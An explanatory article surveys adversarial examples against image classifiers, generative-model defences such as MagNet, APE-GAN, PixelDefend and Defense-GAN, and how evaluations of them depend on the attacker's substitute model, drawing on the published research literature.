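# Generative-model defences against adversarial examples and how far they depend on the attacker's substitute model

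## What are adversarial examples, generative models and substitute models?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can make such a network mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they have since proposed many defences. One family relies on a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new pictures resembling its training data. Some of these defences clean the incoming picture before the classifier receives it, and others use the generated pictures to train a classifier that is harder to fool.

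In many early tests of these defences, the attacker could not see the inner workings of the defended system. The attacker instead worked on a substitute model, a stand-in for that system, and hoped that whatever fooled the substitute would also fool the defended system.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the definition that most of the field works with. Take a natural input x, a measure of distance D and a small number ε. A second input x′ is an adversarial example if

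D(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the model misclassifies x′.

The meaning of the perturbation budget, ε, depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by a tenth of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget is meant to keep the change small enough that the correct label stays the same, and too large a budget defeats that purpose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

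It is unclear how much this game has to do with real security. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls it a toy, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound, but argue that a defence which fails even under this restriction will almost certainly fail without it. That seems a good enough reason to keep the restriction.

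To find x′, the attacker uses the loss L(x, y) from training, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase it. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL to determine whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, and how steeply.

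The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attack changes every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This crude method works because the small changes add up. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, they shift the output by εmn, so the total shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays tiny. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, an ε of 0.25 gave a simple linear-style classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%.

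Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for pulling the result back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD became a standard test partly because of that conjecture, which assumes that the gradients are a useful guide for the attack.

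The third attack turns the problem round. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the wrong label t that they want and look for the smallest change δ that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The function f compares the network's raw scores, before they are converted into probabilities, and is zero or below exactly when t has the highest score. The constant c sets how much the misclassification matters relative to the size of the change, and a binary search finds the smallest c that still works. A setting called κ makes the search continue until t leads by a margin. Carlini and Wagner built such high-confidence examples on an undefended network and found that they were also misclassified by a network protected with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs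 of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time when run directly on distilled networks.

### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks need gradients, and computing a gradient requires the model's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights, the architecture and every detail of the defence. A black-box attacker has none of these and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has some of this information. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), which introduced the best-known defence that cleans inputs with a generative model, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the network and the defence but not their trained parameters.

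"Black-box" is the least precise of these labels, and Goodfellow complains that papers use it inconsistently. A black-box attacker may or may not have the training data. Some attackers may see the full list of probabilities, some only the winning label, and some may send no queries at all. Two papers that both report black-box accuracy can therefore have tested attackers of very different strength.

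Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key that the owner can easily replace. They add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not vice versa.

### Building a substitute out of queries

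An attacker without the target's weights can still use gradients from another model. Training that model on labelled data the attacker has collected takes a lot of data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that needs less, in which the attacker queries the target and uses its outputs as labels.

Their attacker begins with a small seed set, in the main experiment 150 digits from the MNIST test set. The attacker sends these to the target, records the labels that come back and trains a first, poor copy on them. Then comes the step that makes the method work. For each input x the attacker manufactures a new one,

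x + λ · sign(gradient of the copy's output for the label the target gave x),

with λ = 0.1. This moves x in a direction in which the copy's answer is changing, and so towards places where the copy most needs to learn how the target decides. The attacker sends the new inputs to the target for labels, adds them to the set and trains the copy afresh. The set doubles with every round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 examples after six. When the copy is ready, the attacker runs FGSM on it and submits the results to the target. This last move is a transfer attack.

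Papernot and colleagues tested the substitute-model attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them without disclosing its design. MetaMind's model was 94.97% accurate and their substitute only 81.20%, yet at a perturbation budget of 0.3 MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the substitute. They then trained a second substitute, starting from 100 digits they had drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples, respectively, after 800 queries.

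A substitute can therefore classify poorly and still produce adversarial examples that fool the target. It has to reproduce the target's decision boundary, the surface in input space where one label changes to another, and Goodfellow states that transfer improves as the substitute learns that boundary more accurately. The main reported success rates also depend a good deal on allowing large perturbations. Against a target that Papernot and colleagues trained on their own machine, the success rate was 85.22% at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

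### Generative adversarial networks and the data manifold

The generative model in the earlier defences is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. (The "adversarial" is a coincidence of vocabulary: it refers to two networks competing in training, and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.) The generator G takes a short list z of random numbers and outputs a picture. The discriminator D takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two train in alternation on a single objective:

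min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, in the first term over real pictures x and in the second over random z. The discriminator raises the total by giving real pictures high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator lowers it by producing pictures that the discriminator takes for real. In theory the contest ends when generated pictures have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

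GANs are hard to train. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator D outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, though the score can vary only so steeply. The objective is the difference between D's average scores on real and generated data, E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]. It estimates how far one would have to shift the generated distribution to match the real one, and it gives the generator a steadier signal to learn from. Samangouei and colleagues chose this variant for its stability.

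GANs are attractive for defence because of an assumption about how images are distributed. An MNIST digit is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static. The digits occupy a thin region, which researchers usually assume resembles a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Papernot and colleagues met a related problem when they first tried to train substitutes on random noise. The substitutes learned nothing useful, and the researchers thought this was probably because noise is so unlike the inputs the target was built for.

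A generator can be used to approximate the manifold. Since z has far fewer entries than a picture has pixels, the set of everything G can produce, called its range, is a thin surface, and if training went well it lies close to the real pictures. The hope is that an adversarial perturbation pushes a picture off this surface, so that replacing the picture with a nearby point on the surface removes the perturbation. This requires the range to cover the real pictures well and to contain few adversarial examples of its own. The GAN objective addresses only the first requirement, because it doesn't involve the classifier.

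### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The main rival to cleaning the input is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples made against it as it trains. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean picture and the loss on its FGSM version, which cut their deeper network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form:

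min over θ of: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ on the examples the attack finds. The formula also shows why using a weak attack during training is a problem. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained only on FGSM examples learned to resist only FGSM, and PGD still fooled them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) likewise reports that networks trained against one-step attacks remain vulnerable to simple white-box and black-box attacks.

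A network can resist an attack and still be just as easy to fool. One way this happens is through gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker searching for adversarial examples but doesn't remove the examples themselves. The attacker can get round this by using the gradient of a substitute model that has no such defence.

Papernot and colleagues measured this effect by training an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and then attacking it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those computed on a substitute and transferred to the network succeeded 38.54% of the time. The substitute attack succeeded almost four times as often even though it used less knowledge of the network, so the direct attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed.

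Researchers use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design makes gradient masking inevitable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the usual causes: steps with no proper derivative, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of repeated computation through which gradients explode or vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box security at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Generative cleaning is likely to obfuscate gradients too, because it can put an optimisation loop in front of the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues list the difficulty this loop creates for gradient attacks as an advantage of their design.

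A transfer attack avoids the masked gradient, which helps to explain why it is a popular test. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers used the query-trained substitute of Papernot and colleagues to show that their defences held up in a black-box setting. But the transfer test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When Papernot and colleagues trained their network with a budget of 0.3 and attacked with 0.4, the order reversed. The direct attack succeeded 29.56% of the time and the transferred one only 10.30%, so the attack through the substitute missed adversarial examples that the direct attack found.

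In a starker case from 2017, Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% when the attack used a substitute of the same architecture trained only on natural pictures, 64.2% when it used a separately trained copy that had gone through the same adversarial training, and 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients. Only the source of the gradients differed between the tests, yet anyone who had run just the first would have thought the network close to invulnerable. When a defence withstands a transfer attack, the defence may be strong, or the substitute may have been unlike the target.

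## How does a generative model project an input back onto the data manifold?

To clean an input, a generative model replaces it with a similar picture that fits the training data better, and the classifier then labels the replacement. If the replacement is the closest picture that the generator can produce, the step is a projection in the strict sense. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, write the projection of x as G(z*), where

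z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖.

It is rarely possible to find the exact point in a trained generator's range that is nearest to the input, because the range is a curved surface and no formula gives that point. The designs of 2017 and 2018 approximate the projection in different ways, and some never search for the nearest point. Purification is the broader term for any use of a generative model to clean an input before classification.

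### What an exact projection removes

If the generator's range is flat, the projection is easy to compute by hand. Suppose pictures have only three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose values can be negative for simplicity. The generator's range is the plane x₃ = 0, which contains all natural pictures. The classifier computes the score x₁ + 2x₃ and is correct when the score is positive. The clean input (0.5, 0, 0) has a score of 0.5, so the classifier gets it right.

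Now suppose that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6 attacks the bare classifier. The best move is straight against the gradient of the score, which is (1, 0, 2). That vector has length √5, or about 2.24, so the attacker adds

−0.6 · (1, 0, 2) / 2.24 = (−0.268, 0, −0.537).

The score falls to 0.5 − 0.268 − 2 × 0.537 = −0.84, so the classifier misclassifies the picture. Projection onto the plane sets the third pixel back to zero, leaving (0.232, 0, 0). This point's score is +0.23, so the classifier is right again.

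The attack lowered the score by 1.34, of which 1.07 came through x₃. The classifier was easy to push in that direction because x₃ is zero in every natural picture, so training never corrected the weight on it. Designers of generative defences hope that real classifiers have the same weakness.

The score did not return to 0.5, however, because projection removes only the part of a perturbation that lies outside the generator's range. The change of −0.268 in x₁ lies within the plane, so projection did not remove it.

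### MagNet: autoencoders as detector and reformer

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to copy their input to their output. An encoder turns the picture into a hidden representation, and a decoder turns that representation back into a picture. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on normal pictures, to minimise the average squared difference between input and output. Such a network should reproduce a normal picture almost perfectly. Given an adversarial example, it should output a similar picture that looks more like a normal one.

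The gap between input and output also indicates how unusual a picture is. For an autoencoder ae, the reconstruction error is

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ,

and MagNet's basic detector rejects any input whose error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on normal pictures that they had held back from training. On MNIST they allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of these by mistake. They ran one detector with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, and another with ℓ2, which gives more weight to large changes.

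A small perturbation may leave the reconstruction error too low for this detector. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore added detectors that bring in the classifier. These compare P, the classifier's list of probabilities for x, with Q, its list for ae(x), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the whole expression is zero when the two lists agree. A normal picture hardly changes when it passes through the autoencoder, so its probabilities hardly change either. Meng and Chen observed that the probabilities for an adversarial example could shift a lot even when its reconstruction error was small. A very confident classifier, however, gives one label a probability close to 1 in both lists, which hides the difference. To avoid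 this, they divided the classifier's raw scores by a constant, 10 in one detector and 40 in another, before converting them to probabilities.

If any detector flags the input, MagNet rejects it. Otherwise, MagNet passes the input to the reformer, which also uses an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the reformer's output.

The detectors and the reformer compensate for each other's weaknesses. Meng and Chen tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying κ, the confidence setting in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The detectors caught high-confidence adversarial examples because they were far from the normal images, while low-confidence ones were close enough for the reformer to repair. Both parts worked less well in the middle range, where combined accuracy dipped but stayed above 80%.

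Meng and Chen reported that MagNet was more than 99% accurate on MNIST against nine of ten attacks, and more than 75% accurate on CIFAR-10 against all ten, counting a rejected adversarial example as a success. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, so the attacks were computed on the classifier alone. The FGSM tests on MNIST used budgets of only 0.005 and 0.01, at which the undefended classifier was still 96.8% and 91.1% accurate. The Carlini–Wagner attacks were a more serious test. They reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy on MNIST to 0%, while MagNet's was between 92.0% and 99.8%. On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

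Meng and Chen did not claim security against an attacker who has the defence's parameters. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the reformer, it succeeded essentially every time. To make the defence harder to predict, they trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that rewarded each for differing from the group's average, and picked one at random at test time. An attack built on one autoencoder left accuracy above 90% when MagNet used any of the other seven. With a random pick, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what one would expect if the attack worked only when MagNet picked the autoencoder it was built on, which happens one time in eight.

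So the scheme depends on attacks failing to transfer between autoencoders, but Carlini and Wagner soon built attacks that did transfer, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). Meng and Chen had already conceded that their good results might only mean that the attacks available at the time were too weak.

### APE-GAN: a generator trained to undo an attack

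In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to reverse adversarial perturbations. It takes an attacked image instead of random numbers and outputs a cleaned one in a single pass, so the defence needs no search when it runs.

The training data are pairs, each consisting of a clean picture x and the FGSM version x′ made from it. A discriminator learns to tell clean pictures from cleaned ones, and the generator learns to minimise

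0.7 × (mean squared pixel error between G(x′) and x) + 0.3 × (adversarial loss).

The pixel error is meant to make the output match the particular original. The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator classifies the output as generated, so it should discourage outputs that are close to the original in pixels but look unnatural. Because the discriminator learned faster than the generator, Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice in each round.

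They tested the design on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier's error on FGSM examples fell from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST, from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet. The generator also helped against attacks it had not been trained on, cutting the error under the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST from 100% to 1.5%. It did less well against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, which look quite unlike FGSM noise. The version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the number of changed pixels still caused an error of 27.0%, and JSMA, a similar attack, caused 38.6%.

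The defence's error rate also depended on the size of the perturbation. Shen and colleagues trained the MNIST generator on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. When they raised the budget to 0.4 at test time, the error rose from 2.8% to 21.0%. On CIFAR-10, where the training budget was 0.1, testing with a budget of 0.2 raised the error from 26.4% to 45.2%. The defence raised the error on clean images slightly, from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST, from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 24.0% on ImageNet.

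Shen and colleagues described their setting as white-box, but they computed the adversarial examples on the classifier alone, without the generator. This matters because a feed-forward generator is not guaranteed to output a picture near the original when its input differs from its training inputs. Carlini and Wagner attacked the generator and classifier together. Their adversarial pictures were on average 4.3 away from the originals, and the generator, which was meant to remove the perturbation, increased that distance to 5.8.

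### PixelDefend: searching for a more probable picture

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, replaced the single pass with a search, and used a generative model that can assign a probability to any picture. Their model, PixelCNN, works through the picture row by row and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these predictions:

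p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here the data manifold is a region of high probability, and purification moves the image towards it. The model has no low-dimensional z and no thin surface to project onto.

Song and colleagues first checked whether adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a separate classifier with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to the adversarial examples than to clean images, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. But random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. Low probability is therefore a sign that someone may have altered an image, but it does not by itself explain why a classifier mislabels it.

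The same numbers provide a test for suspicious inputs. If T of the N training pictures are no more probable than the new input, the input's p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

A very small p-value means that the input is less probable than almost everything in the training set. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, compares the design with MagNet because a single model can serve as both detector and reformer.

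To repair an input x, Song and colleagues look for the most probable picture within a fixed distance of it:

maximise p(x*), subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

No known method can find the most probable image within ε_defend of the input in reasonable time. A standard gradient-based optimiser usually lowered the probability. PixelDefend instead goes through the pixels in order. For each colour channel of each pixel, it uses the PixelCNN to find the most probable value within ε_defend of the original, given the pixels already cleaned, and writes that value in. If ε_defend is 16 and the original value is 100, the new value must lie between 84 and 116. This greedy method can miss a better combination, because a good choice for an early pixel may rule out good choices later. It made attacked images more probable, though still less probable than clean ones.

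ε_defend must be large enough to let the procedure move the picture into the high-probability region, but small enough to preserve what the picture shows. An extremely large value would turn every input into the single most probable picture. Song and colleagues used 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, expecting these values to exceed the attacker's budget. With an ordinary classifier, clean accuracy fell from 92% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 88% on Fashion-MNIST.

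They also tried an adaptive version, meant to leave pictures unchanged if they are already probable enough. Combined with adversarial training on FGSM examples, it kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90%. But they set the probability threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, so, as they say, this version no longer works independently of the attack.

The main claim of the PixelDefend paper is that adaptive PixelDefend combined with FGSM adversarial training reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84% on Fashion-MNIST under the strongest attack tested, compared with 32% and 63% for the best rival defence, adversarial training with an iterative attack. Purification in front of an ordinary classifier of the same design reached 46% on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget of 8, which is a fairer measure of what purification contributes on its own.

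The procedure cleans only 3.6 CIFAR-10 images a second on one graphics card, and at the time this slowness looked like an advantage. Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by treating the cleaning steps as extra layers of the network. The gradients vanished, and the attack took ten hours to produce 100 images that failed to fool the system. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples were hard to find, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported an attack that found them.

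### Defense-GAN: searching the generator's range

Samangouei and colleagues came closest to projection in the strict sense. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's own training pictures, without the labels, and put its generator in front of the classifier. For an input x, Defense-GAN works as follows:

1. Draw R random starting values of z.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent, z ← z − η · ∇_z ‖G(z) − x‖², where η is the step size.
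3. Keep the z with the smallest error, call it z*, and classify G(z*).

The restarts are necessary because the error has many local minima. For example, a search for the closest match to a handwritten 7 might start from a generated 0 and change it a little at a time. The search may get stuck at some other digit from which every small change makes the match worse, and a different starting point may lead to a closer match.

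The classifier receives only pictures that the generator can produce, whatever the attacker submits, though these can still be pictures of the wrong thing. This rules out the kind of failure that Carlini and Wagner observed in APE-GAN, where cleaning could produce an arbitrary picture with a larger perturbation than before.

Samangouei and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect that clean pictures come through unharmed. As with an ordinary GAN, training reaches its optimum only when generated and real pictures have the same distribution. If the generator and discriminator have enough capacity to represent the data, and if training converges to that optimum, then

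E[ min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖ ] → 0,

where the average E is over real pictures x and the arrow refers to the number of training steps. In the limit, then, the generator can reproduce a real picture almost exactly, and cleaning should not change the classifier's answer.

The argument applies only in the limit of training, which no actual GAN reaches, and only to the best possible z, which Defense-GAN may not find in its L steps and R restarts. Samangouei and colleagues separately hypothesise that projection removes adversarial noise, on the grounds that the noise has a different distribution from the training images.

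Accuracy depended heavily on the number of restarts, because even a good GAN is of little use if the search fails to find the right z. In a test on MNIST with 100 steps, accuracy with no attack was 70.4% with a single start, 98.1% with ten restarts and 99.7% with twenty. Accuracy on FGSM examples, built on a substitute model with a budget of 0.3, rose from 53.3% with a single start to 94.6% with twenty restarts.

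With ten restarts, increasing the number of steps kept raising accuracy on clean MNIST digits, from 92.7% at 25 steps to 99.6% at 1,600. Accuracy on the attacked digits rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600.

Samangouei and colleagues explain the fall by the search's target, which is the attacked picture, x + δ, because the defender does not have x. Given enough steps, the search finds a z that reproduces some of δ. As in the plane example, this is the part of δ that lies within the range, which an exact projection keeps. Some of Defense-GAN's protection in this test seems to have come from stopping the search before it could copy the finer details of the attack. The best stopping point may depend on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues admit that choosing L and R without knowing the attack could be difficult.

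More steps also take more time, because they have to run one after another. A reconstruction with 50 steps and one start took 0.137 seconds on a single graphics card of the period. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, L, so the 200 steps of the main experiments would take about four times as long. Using ten restarts raised the 50-step time only to 0.170 seconds, because restarts can run in parallel. Samangouei and colleagues considered the running time acceptable for most applications.

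The search produces a detection test at no extra cost. A clean picture should lie close to the generator's range and an adversarial example further away, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

for some chosen threshold θ. This resembles MagNet's basic detector, with the generator's best match in place of the autoencoder's output. It worked well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when L and R were large. With a poor search, even clean pictures have large errors and the two groups are harder to tell apart. Very small perturbations were also difficult to detect without many false alarms, which is what one would expect, since a picture that has hardly moved cannot be far from the range.

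Samangouei and colleagues claimed that Defense-GAN worked with any classifier and against any attack, black-box or white-box. Using 200 steps and ten restarts, they reported MNIST accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9% for four classifiers under three white-box attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, the same classifiers scored 62.9% to 89.6% under white-box FGSM. For gender classification on CelebA, a collection of colour face photographs, accuracy was at least 91.4% under FGSM but only 74.7% to 82.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Stronger attacks later overturned the white-box claims.

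Jalal and colleagues describe an almost identical design, Invert-and-Classify, which works with any generator or decoder that has a low-dimensional input. It searches for z by gradient descent, rejects x if ‖G(z*) − x‖ is at least η (here a distance threshold), and otherwise classifies G(z*). In effect, it makes Samangouei and colleagues' detection test a fixed part of the procedure. Jalal and colleagues introduced the design to develop an attack, never recommended it as a defence, and described it as ineffective in their section heading.

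### What happens when the generator is poor

All of these defences replace clean pictures as well as attacked ones, so a bad generative model can cause errors even without an attacker. In the plane example, if training had gone slightly wrong, the generator's range might have been the plane x₃ = −0.3. The nearest point to the clean input (0.5, 0, 0) would then be (0.5, 0, −0.3). Its score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the classifier would get an unaltered picture wrong.

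Samangouei and colleagues also warn that Defense-GAN loses accuracy on both original and adversarial pictures if its GAN is badly trained or tuned. They trained some classifiers on original pictures and others on the generator's reconstructions, and expected them to perform similarly because a good reconstruction should be almost the same as the original. On clean MNIST digits, with 200 steps and ten restarts, the accuracies were close, at 97.1% for the classifier trained on originals and 98.6% for the one trained on reconstructions. On clean Fashion-MNIST pictures, they were 83.7% and 91.5%. The classifier trained on real pictures of clothing had trouble with the generator's versions, which suggests that the generator's range was still some way from the data even on this simple set.

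## How are generative models used to train robust classifiers?

A generative model can also help train the classifier. After training, the defender can discard the generator and run the classifier alone. The attacker can then compute gradients without going through a search or cleaning network, so PGD is a more reliable test of such a classifier than of Defense-GAN.

Researchers have used generative models to produce the perturbations that a classifier learns to resist, to define a space in which to search for adversarial examples, and to supply extra images for ordinary adversarial training.

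### Generators that produce the perturbations

*Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) replaces FGSM's fixed formula with a second network, the generator G. G takes as input the gradient Δ of the probability F_y that the classifier gives to the correct label y, rather than random numbers. Δ has one value for each colour channel of each pixel, and G outputs a perturbation of the same size. G can learn any function of the gradient, whereas FGSM keeps only its sign.

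The two networks minimise different losses:

generator: F_y(x + G(Δ)) + c · ‖G(Δ)‖²

classifier: ½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + G(Δ), y)

The generator's first term rewards perturbations that make the correct label improbable, and its second term penalises large ones. If c is too small, the generator finds the trivial solution of an enormous perturbation, and if c is too large, it outputs nothing at all. Training repeats two steps:

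1. Draw a batch of pictures, compute Δ for each, and update the generator once.
2. Draw another batch, perturb it with the generator, and update the classifier once on the clean and perturbed versions.

Lee and colleagues argued that the generator would stay close to optimal as long as the classifier changed slowly. But they set the generator's learning rate to a thousandth of the classifier's, so the generator probably did not keep up.

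They tested their classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, using a one-step gradient attack with an ℓ2 limit. They built the adversarial examples first on each network itself and then on an undefended substitute. In both tests, their classifier was more accurate than one trained on FGSM examples. Neither test included multi-step attacks, which had often defeated classifiers trained against one-step attacks. The clearest gain was on clean pictures, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100. Training took three to four times as long as with FGSM.

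Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, pointed out that these two losses do not add up to a single game. In their version, both networks work on the same objective:

min over θ, max over φ of: Σ L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ L(θ, x + ε·G_φ(x), y),

where θ are the classifier's weights, φ are the generator's, and the sums run over the training pictures. The generator takes the picture itself instead of its gradient, and its last layer keeps every output between −1 and 1, so the perturbation can never exceed the budget ε. Wang and Yu weighted the two sums equally.

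They found that the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could settle at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more steps would have made it stronger. They therefore gave the generator five gradient steps on each batch for every classifier update. They also penalised the squared gradient of the objective with respect to φ to discourage classifier updates that the generator could immediately undo.

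Their tests on CIFAR-10 used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/256. They generated the adversarial examples using the classifier itself and three substitutes with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The table gives the accuracy of their classifier and of one trained on PGD examples.

| Source of the PGD examples | Classifier trained against a generator | Classifier trained on PGD examples |
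|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | 75.3% |
| Undefended substitute | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| Substitute trained on PGD examples | 74.0% | 55.7% |
| Substitute trained against a generator | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| The classifier itself | 44.3% | 41.2% |

For both classifiers, the substitute trained in the same way did the most damage. Wang and Yu concluded that keeping the training method secret might help. The pattern did not always hold. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the substitute trained on PGD examples did the most damage to every classifier.

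The white-box comparison also depended on the size of the network. With a network ten times as wide, the classifier trained on PGD examples scored 60.2% under white-box PGD, while the classifier trained against a generator scored 49.6%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the scores were 92.9% and 87.1%, respectively. In the MNIST transfer tests, however, the two classifiers scored similarly, at 95% or above, whichever substitute supplied the examples. Wang and Yu mainly claimed robustness against black-box attacks, and their results support little beyond that claim.

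### Why resistance to one generator may not extend to others

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation of each picture separately. A generator has to use one set of weights φ for all pictures, which limits the perturbations it can produce. All of them lie within the budget, so

max over φ of Σ L(θ, x + ε·G_φ(x), y) ≤ Σ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Training lowers the left-hand side, but the right-hand side can stay high. Wang and Yu deliberately accepted this gap. They thought that a generator with no direct access to θ was closer to a black-box attacker, and that training on the hardest PGD examples reduced accuracy on clean images too much.

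A classifier trained against a generator can remain vulnerable to attacks the generator hasn't learned. Suppose a classifier scores a two-pixel image as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights positive, and each pixel may change by up to ε. The best attack lowers the score by ε(w₁ + w₂). A generator that has learned to change only x₁ lowers it by εw₁, and training can make this generator ineffective by shrinking w₁ towards zero. Another generator that changes x₂ would still lower the score by εw₂. If the first generator kept learning, it would switch to x₂ during training and the classifier would have to adapt, but the generator may get stuck or learn too slowly to switch.

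Wang and Yu's own tests suggest that their classifier learned to resist one generator's perturbations without becoming robust to everything such a generator could learn. They froze their CIFAR-10 classifier and trained new generators to attack it. A new generator with the same design as the one used in training cut the classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 53.7%. Against a classifier trained on PGD examples, the best new generator lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points.

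The attack's success again depended on the substitute model. A generator trained against an undefended network cut that network's accuracy from 91.6% to 6.1%. When Wang and Yu used the same generator's perturbations on a classifier defended by their method, accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%. So the generator needed access to the defended model, or a similar one, to find the classifier's remaining weaknesses.

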